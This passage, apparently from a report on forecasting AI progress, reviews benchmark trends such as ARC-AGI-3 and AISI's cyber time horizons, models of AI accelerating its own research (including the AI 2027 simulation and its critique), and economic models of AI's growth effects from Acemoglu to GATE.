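Later work has tried to predict the jump itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear at a smaller scale than usual. By tracking how far the jump moved as they added training data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. That is a fairly short forecasting range, and the method requires access to the models and suitable training examples.

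Another approach is to forecast general capability first and then use the formula of Ho and colleagues to calculate the score on a particular benchmark. If capability starts at GPT-5's level of 2.65 and rises by 0.55 units a year, the scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 5 are 0.1%, 1.8%, 22% and 82% in successive years. Capability rises at a constant pace, but someone watching only the scores would see two years of near-failure followed by rapid success.

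The estimate of difficulty is the weak point. An estimate that is 0.5 units too high makes the predicted rise come 11 months late. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat. The forecast is therefore least reliable just before an ability appears.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It consists of game-like environments whose rules an AI has to work out for itself. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI score in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for OpenAI's model on 3 September. The last score used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to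 the test, so it is the fair one to compare with earlier scores.

Scores on the benchmark rose extremely fast, but nobody can show that the rise was a discontinuity, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity compares progress with an earlier rate, and a statistical test for a structural break requires many more than three scores.

The scores allow a rough check on whether progress sped up. In percentage points, the gain rose from about 7 a month before July to 24 a month afterwards. On a log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which straightens out an S-shaped curve, the three scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a gain of about one unit a month in both periods. Three scores can't establish a steady trend, but they show that the apparent acceleration depends on the scale.

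The scores started near zero largely because designers of a new benchmark usually look for tasks that existing models fail, so earlier improvements hardly register. The harness also has a large effect. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Comparing that figure with the 0.5% from March would mix progress in models with a change of harness. The best reading is that models improved quickly at this kind of task, and that the test's floor made the improvement look more sudden than it was.

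### Britain's cyber trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a longer series of measurements for hacking. It estimates an 80% time horizon from tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

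The revision alone would have shortened a planner's timetable considerably. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Growth from there to eight hours would take 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one. The newer rate describes growth since late 2024, more than a year before the revision, so the revision does not mean that progress sped up between November and February. By February the estimate was fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

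The results for the two newer models are harder to interpret because both models reached the limits of the test. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. So AISI can tell that both models are above the trend, but not how far above. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

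Other tests suggest that the improvement was real. AISI also runs two simulated attacks on small company networks, which require much longer planning. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. But Mythos Preview stands out much less on METR's software tasks, where AISI calculates that including it shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. The unexpected improvement may be partly specific to hacking, although METR's suite also had few tasks left that were too hard for this model.

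AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. Two results from about the same time cannot settle this, because a single step and a faster rate can explain them equally well. After a step, later models should stay a constant number of doublings above the old trend line, whereas with a faster rate the gap should grow with each generation. To tell the difference, AISI needs tasks long enough for those later models to fail, and it is developing harder ones.

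## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI changes the pace of its own development, a trend line can show the change only as an unexplained bend. Some forecasters therefore model the cause directly, as a feedback loop in which better AI adds to research effort and the extra effort produces better AI.

### The growth equation and the returns parameter

These models borrow an equation that economists use to describe how research improves technology. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from the version that Alan Chan and colleagues applied to AI in September 2026:

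improvement in *A* per unit of time = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^(*λ*)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is effective research labour. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is *E*^(*λ*)/*A*^(*β*). Doubling the labour therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*). Doubling software quality divides it by 2^(*β*), because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

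While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so each doubling of *A* has both effects. The returns parameter, *r* = *λ*/*β*, determines which effect is larger. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date, as a time horizon does when its doubling times keep shrinking. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth fades unless something else, such as more researchers or chips, keeps adding to *E*.

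Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, which makes *r* about 1.39. They also cite an estimate of *r* with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. The table shows what different values of *r* imply if AI has just taken over all research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *β* stays at 1.01. Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, and thirty are a billionfold.

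| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21% longer | 10 years | 549 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 5.2 years | 37 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 3.8 years | 11 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.8 years | 4.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.386 | 24% shorter | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
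| 2.094 | 54% shorter | 0.7 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |

Moving *r* from 0.9 to 1.1, a small part of its interval, changes the forecast from progress that slows down to progress that keeps accelerating. Uncertainty about *r* is therefore also uncertainty about the shape of the curve, as with the exponent in the equation for time-horizon growth.

Chan and colleagues treat the infinite value as the point where the equation breaks down, not as a prediction, and they expect physical limits to push *r* below 1 eventually. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

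Because training runs take months, Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. With any delay, even a day, *A* remains finite at every date, however large *r* is. Growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and an *r* of 1.386, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months. A planner should therefore ignore the date when the model without a delay reaches infinity, but take the rapid growth before it seriously.

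Uncertainty about *r* also makes the average date useless. Li and colleagues fitted an illustrative distribution to the 90% interval, which gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. In those cases, the median time from full automation to infinity is 17 months, and there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. Overall, the chance of an explosion within five years of full automation is about 63%, the chance of a later one is 11%, and the chance of none is 26%.

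The mean waiting time is infinite even if one counts only the cases that explode. The wait is inversely proportional to the gap between *λ* and *β*, so values of *r* just above 1 produce waits of centuries or more. A Monte Carlo simulation would still produce a finite average, but it would tend to rise with more runs. Medians and probabilities of an explosion by a given date do not have this problem.

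### Biological anchors and the first takeoff model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, known as the biological anchors report, did not model AI speeding up AI research. It estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The inputs were how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, the price of computation, and the most anyone would spend.

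Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra used six estimates based on biology. The lowest, with 5% of the weight, was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest, with 10%, was the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave another 10% to an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and 65% to three based on training a neural network comparable to the brain. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.

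Cotra's weighted mixture of anchors, a form of model averaging, gave a median of about 2050. The choice of anchor mattered most. If affordable computation, including the gains from better algorithms, grew tenfold every three years (an invented rate), the lowest and highest anchors would be 51 years apart. Unlike a forecast from one anchor, the mixture showed readers this spread. However, Cotra set the weights by judgement, and two years later she moved her personal median to 2040. The model also fixed the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, so an AI that could do half of all research would not have made the next AI arrive any sooner.

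Tom Davidson's 2023 report, also for Open Philanthropy, added the missing feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. In Davidson's model, AI can do a growing share of tasks as the computation used to train it increases. It then speeds up work on both algorithms and chips, and the economic growth it produces pays for more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe Davidson's framework as an early formal model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative.

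Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI instantly does the steps that used to take 80% of a project's time, while people take as long as before on the other 20%. The project then finishes five times as fast, and any further speedup has to come from the human steps. Davidson's equations are less strict than this example, but they also make the remaining human tasks a bottleneck.

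The main output of Davidson's model was the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson gave a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and a 25% chance that it would take less than one. The estimate depended most on how much more training computation the second kind of AI would need than the first. His best guess was 10,000 times as much. If computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years and a 100-fold increase would take two. The date of full automation depended more on the total computation required, and Davidson, like Cotra, had little direct evidence about that.

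### The AI 2027 simulation

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about AI becoming superintelligent, with a timelines simulation to support it. The simulation forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland assumed a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic assumed a month and a half. Each put roughly 40% on exponential growth and 40% on superexponential growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A Monte Carlo simulation then shortened the timelines to account for AI's help with research. Different forecasters' inputs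 gave median arrival dates for a superhuman coder of 2027, 2028 and 2032.

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the code, mainly criticizing the superexponential curve. With these inputs, the curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

The starting point matters little on this curve. If AI's help with research is left out, a horizon of 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, or 29 months, to reach a month and a half of work. A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, would need another 36 doublings, but these would add only 15 months. On an exponential curve they would add more than 13 years.

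One reader tried this starting value in the actual simulation. The most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, probably because the runs without superexponential growth took much longer. So the full forecast depended on current capability, but its earliest and most widely discussed dates came largely from the shape of the curve.

The infinity in the curve did not invalidate the model, because the simulation stopped using the curve once the AI reached the target, as the critic acknowledged. A more serious problem was that the program used the same starting horizon and the same 10% reduction in every run. The published distributions therefore left out any uncertainty about the reduction, which was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

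The critic also applied the simulation's formula for the research speed-up to past years. It put the pace of research at about 1.1 times the baseline in 2025, but only about 0.6 times in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. Even the "exponential" runs weren't exponential in calendar time, because the program applied the simulated speed-up to them as well. Neither of the median curves matched METR's past measurements well.

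The forecasters preferred their other method, which started by estimating when AI would match the best human performance on METR's RE-Bench tasks. The write-up presented a logistic curve fitted to past scores, but the program used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The critic first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table. He still thought readers would assume the dates came from the fitted curve.

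### What the forecasters conceded and changed

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied within days and paid the critic a $500 bounty for finding errors. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the simulation. They had cited the shrinking delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it as an argument for superexponential growth, but dropped this argument because the critic had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the forecasting model, and promised to fix several misleading descriptions.

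They did not accept that the main conclusion was wrong. They argued that a forecaster has to estimate important influences even without data, since leaving one out is also an assumption, and called their simulation the "least bad" model available. They calculated that without superexponential growth, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but the probability would still be above 10%. Lifland granted that the large number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

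If forecasters choose most of a model's inputs by judgement, the simulation shows policymakers whether the forecasters' beliefs are consistent and what follows from them, but it does not provide evidence independent of those beliefs.

An updated version was already on the project's website when the critique appeared, and it allowed the reduction in doubling times to vary. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, though it still put the chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 at 25–40%. Lifland later added to the reply that changes prompted by the critique might move his median significantly.

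The *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, was the larger revision. It replaced the separate models of timelines and takeoff with a single three-stage model. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, and the projected date for this depends heavily on extrapolating METR's time horizons. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress accelerates only if AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

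The AI Futures Project now forecasts automated coding three to five years later than it did before. It attributes much of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The critic had cast doubt on the same part of the old simulation by running it backward. The rebuilt model still depends greatly on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

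METR responded in February 2026 with its much smaller model, which predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. METR defends the model's simplicity by arguing that complex models can be more accurate but are also easier to overfit and harder to understand. Having few parameters makes a model easier to check, but does not by itself reduce structural uncertainty.

### Improvements that arrive at random

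In all these models, a run with fixed inputs produces a single date. Real research advances through separate discoveries whose timing nobody can predict exactly. In their October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues rebuilt the feedback equation with improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies *A* by a fixed factor and, if *r* is above 1, makes the next one likely to arrive sooner.

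Adding randomness leaves the threshold for an explosion at *r* = 1 but replaces the single date with a distribution, whose width depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses an *r* of 1.386 and counts months from the start of full automation. The last three columns describe an observer trying to distinguish the explosion from steady exponential growth, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

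| Each improvement raises *A* by | Mean time to infinity | 5th to 95th percentile | Improvements observed before deciding | Mean time of decision | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
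| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When progress comes from many small improvements, slow and lucky discoveries average out, so the date is fairly predictable and the observer gets a useful warning. With a few large improvements, a single slow or lucky discovery can shift the date by months, and most of the explosion has to happen before the observer has enough improvements to judge.

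These warning times are optimistic because they assume an observer who sees every improvement on the day it occurs, knows the initial rate of improvements, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. Outside observers see only a few model releases a year. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably.

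The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the explosion approaches. If each improvement doubles *A*, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. If a government needs 12 months to put an emergency measure in place, there is a 14% chance that the explosion comes first, even if the government starts on the first day, when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months. The model therefore supports starting a plan when the doubling time falls to a certain level, rather than on a calendar date.

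Li and colleagues present their dates as illustrations rather than forecasts. The size of an improvement determines most of the results in the table, but nothing in the data measures it directly. The model also leaves out computing power and training data, either of which could slow research down.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires:

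return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research, which corresponds to *r*, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of about 15% per point.

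They roughly estimated the actual effect by comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below what the loop would need to sustain itself.

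Several things suggest that even 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. Total research effort also rises by less than the staff's own speed-up, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour.

But the comparison averages over more than a year in which AI's usefulness was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the recent effect would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

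The threshold is just as uncertain. The assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year comes from a 2024 estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times. If research effort still triples each year, the higher estimate raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak for now is reasonable given the limited evidence, but replacing one published estimate with another could reverse it.

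Other evidence from 2026 shows AI doing more research work but does not measure the strength of the feedback loop. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff and found that Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. These figures describe activity and skill at particular tasks, and a company could use agents much more without finding many more good ideas.

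An acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training involves two processes and AI can improve only one. If each process uses half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. AI might also become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, including parts of AI research, without improving as fast at the broader work that matters to the economy.

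*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that AI progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, for example because researchers are more productive to begin with. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research can also become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved about 1.9 times as fast as before therefore doesn't show whether the loop has become self-amplifying.

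Measuring one company at a time could also miss the change, because in the same model, organisations that share improvements can together form a self-amplifying system even if none would be self-amplifying alone. The necessary data are not public for the industry or for most companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and they ask companies to publish that amount along with their spending on staff and experiments.

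## From capability to effects on the economy and energy use

Even a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do would leave its effects on the economy and energy use uncertain. Those effects also depend on whether firms decide that AI systems are worth their cost, reorganise work around them, and get staff, customers and regulators to accept them. They depend too on whether the necessary data centres and power lines are built. Capability forecasts don't cover these steps, so forecasters need further models, which add their own parameter and structural uncertainty.

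*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, uses separate parameters for the growth of capability and the speed of adoption. It describes the speed of adoption as critical, because slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt to job losses. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI can already do a certain job and 10% of firms use it. If the ratio of users to non-users grows by 35% a year, a third of firms use it after five years. If the ratio grows 2.5-fold a year, 92% do, even though the AI is no more capable.

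### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a large set of tasks and AI as something that makes some of them cheaper. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that holds for small changes:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu takes his inputs from earlier studies:

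| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the US economy in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% |
| Share of the economy affected (the product of the first two) | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labour costs on affected tasks | 27% |
| Average saving in total costs, since labour is a little over half of costs | 14.4% |

Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity leads to more investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1–1.6% over the decade. Acemoglu also thinks the 27% saving is too high for many tasks, because the experiments behind it tested work that is easy to learn and easy to judge. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate of the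 TFP gain to 0.53%.

If firms could profitably use AI for every exposed task, instead of 23% of them, the formula would give a ten-year gain of 2.9%. The 23% figure therefore reduces the estimated gain by more than three quarters, but it comes from a study of computer vision, while the rest of the calculation is about language models.

Other economists have put larger numbers into similar models. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly 8 to 20 times Acemoglu's figure. Their range depends on adoption and on how many tasks are profitable to automate. Acemoglu's first draft put the gain at 0.71% over ten years. In a response on Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen thought 0.71 percentage points every year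 would be plausible. These are disagreements about parameters, and better data on costs and adoption could narrow them.

The formula is also structurally limited because it describes only a one-off gain. Once the affected tasks have become cheaper, growth returns to its earlier rate. Halving the cost of everything in the economy would double productivity, adding about 7% a year if it took a decade, but the formula includes no mechanism by which this would make the next doubling easier.

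*Contra Acemoglu on AI* begins its critique with the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping people with tasks they still do, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His ten-year estimate counts only the first two. Acemoglu gives reasons to expect little from the others within a decade, and MIT quotes him as saying that nobody yet knows where new tasks for people will come from. That is fair, but it is a reason to treat their contribution as uncertain, whereas the estimate sets it to zero.

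Models like this take their inputs from observed work, use arithmetic that anyone can check, and don't require a forecast of AI that nobody has built. They are probably the best guide to what the AI systems of the early 2020s would do if firms adopted them gradually. They are much less reliable for the 2030s if time horizons keep doubling every few months, because the list of exposed tasks is based on what people thought GPT-4 and software built on it could do.

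### GATE and models with wide automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets the set of automated tasks grow. It is an integrated assessment model, like the ones that join the climate to the economy, but with AI in place of the climate. It has three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better software:

effective compute = number of chips × computation per chip × software efficiency

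The second part turns effective compute into labour. Larger training runs widen the range of tasks AI can do, and more computation for running the trained systems adds "digital workers" to those tasks. The third part combines people, AI and capital into output. In outline:

*L* = (∫₀¹ *ℓ*(*i*)^*ρ* d*i*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*, *N*)

Here *ℓ*(*i*) is the amount of labour, human or AI, on task *i*, and *L* is the resulting total effective labour. The parameter *ρ* sets how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Output *Y* depends on *L*, on capital *K*, such as machines and buildings, and on resources *N*, such as land, whose supply is fixed. Doubling all three inputs doubles output.

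The model then divides output between consumption and investment. Some of the investment buys chips and funds hardware and software research, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again. This loop runs through the whole economy, so it is broader than the one in which AI speeds up AI research.

The loop becomes powerful when AI can do every task, because an economy can manufacture chips and robots but not people. Suppose every dollar of chips, robots and other capital then produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10% of the capital wears out each year. If people reinvest a quarter of output, the economy grows by 0.25 × 50% − 10% = 2.5% a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 15%, and if they reinvest three quarters, by 27.5%. These invented figures leave out research, which would raise growth, and scarce land and energy, which would lower it.

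Epoch AI published GATE as an interactive tool for exploring scenarios, so its results depend on the settings a user chooses. Published scenarios for AI's effect on economic growth now vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, including Acemoglu's estimate, a Goldman Sachs forecast for widespread adoption, an AGI scenario by the economist Anton Korinek, and a claim by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The table applies each to a world economy that would otherwise grow by 2.07% a year.

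| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Size of the economy after ten years (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | none | 123 |
| Acemoglu | 1.1–1.6% higher after ten years | 124–125 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% higher after ten years | 131 |
| Korinek, after full automation | growth of 18% a year | 523 |
| Aschenbrenner | growth of 30% a year | 1,379 |

In the last two rows, fast growth is assumed to start immediately and last the whole decade. This is generous, because both authors expect it to begin later.

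### Why substitution matters so much

The gap between a few per cent and a fivefold increase depends largely on *ρ*. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the rest. When it is above 1, an economy can largely make up for tasks that stay scarce by doing more of the others.

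In a simple example, all tasks start out equally important. AI takes over half of them and multiplies the amount of work done on that half, while people do the other half as before. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes, ignoring capital and resources.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI does 100 times as much | AI does a million times as much | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
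| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, increasing AI work a millionfold instead of a hundredfold adds almost nothing to output, because the half of the tasks done by people limits how much can be produced. With an elasticity of 2, the same change multiplies output by more than 8,000. A forecaster could know exactly how capable AI will be and still not know which elasticity applies.

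Output also depends on what happens to the displaced workers. GATE includes two extreme cases, in which they either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. If they all move in this example, the remaining tasks have twice as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundredfold increase in AI work, output then rises 3.9-fold instead of doubling.

The share of tasks that AI can't do is just as important. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour and no movement of workers, output can rise at most 2-fold if AI does 50% of tasks, 10-fold if it does 90% and 100-fold if it does 99%. The limit disappears only when AI can do every task. Most of the possible growth therefore depends on automating the last few tasks, which may be the ones that need physical skill, legal responsibility or a human presence.

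Acemoglu's result hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution. If AI cuts costs by 14.4% on 4.6% of tasks, the same equation gives a productivity gain of 0.67% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.75% with an elasticity of 2. Substitution starts to matter when the changes are large, so his formula is a good approximation for small effects but can't show whether the effects will stay small.

Like the returns parameter *r* in models of AI research, the elasticity is formally a parameter but acts like a structural choice, because output has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. Economists can't measure the elasticity directly for work that AI doesn't yet do.

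*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) demonstrates how much calibration alone can change a model's results. It adds AI to the climate-economy model DICE and runs the same equations with two calibrations. One treats AI like earlier information and communication technology and gives modest gains. The other treats it like an industrial revolution and makes economic growth about 2.3 times as fast, which is faster than in any of the standard socioeconomic pathways that climate researchers use.

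### How believable is explosive growth?

Growth models with wide automation include a possibility that Acemoglu's formula leaves out, which is that AI could do all the work people do, including research. Labour would then no longer limit growth, and standard economic theory would allow very fast growth. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

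But the theory doesn't establish that its conditions will hold. There is no record of a developed economy growing by 18% a year for long, so nobody can test these models against data on such growth. The 50% estimate is conditional on AI replacing people across the economy, which a long time horizon in software would not demonstrate.

GATE also simplifies in ways that push its results in different directions. In the model, an all-seeing planner makes every investment decision to maximise the value of consumption over time. Real investors are less certain and less coordinated, so the standard version probably overstates how quickly they would invest in AI. Epoch AI offers an optional extension in which uncertainty about returns can moderate investment. Leaving out shortages of training data could make the model's AI progress too fast, while leaving out productivity growth from sources other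 than AI makes its total growth too slow.

GATE also assumes that the list of tasks never changes. People may find new work that they do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do, and this would create new bottlenecks as AI removed the old ones. Users can slow automation or make tasks harder to substitute, but no setting adds new tasks. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate has the same gap, though the gap matters more over several decades.

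These two kinds of model contradict each other less than their results suggest. Acemoglu estimates what a limited set of AI tools would add in ten years, while the explosive-growth models estimate what would follow from AI that can do almost everything. In practice, the difficult case is between these two, where AI can do much of the work in an office but the economy still depends on people for the rest. Forecasts for that case are sensitive to assumptions about substitution and adoption, and there is little evidence on either.

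### What economists expect if capability is fixed

Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone agreed about AI capability. Their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with a strong record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public.

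Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030. They then forecast the economy both unconditionally and assuming each scenario came true. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but the scenarios did not specify how widely people would use it. The table shows the economists' median forecasts and their average probability for each scenario.

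| Scenario for 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Probability | US GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | Share of work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance software engineers, and most people in most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% |
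| Unconditional | – | – | 2.5% | 10.1% |

As the last column shows, the economists expect AI to assist with less than a quarter of working hours even if it surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives their reasons, which include the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

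The economists are no more certain about growth when they assume a given level of AI capability. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% interval for growth in 2025–2029 runs from 1.2% to 5.5%, wider than their unconditional interval of 1.0% to 4.0%. For 2045–2049 it runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, with a median of 3.5%, compared with the AI specialists' median of 5.3%. The economists also expect labour force participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and they attribute around 10 million of the lost workers to AI.

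Karger and colleagues then used the law of total variance to divide the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 by source. Differences between the capability scenarios account for about 5% of it. The other 95% is within scenarios, with about 79% of the total coming from each economist's own uncertainty about the economy and 16% from disagreement between economists. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3%.

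On these figures, knowing the true scenario would reduce the typical standard deviation of the growth forecast only from 1.49 to about 1.45 percentage points. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

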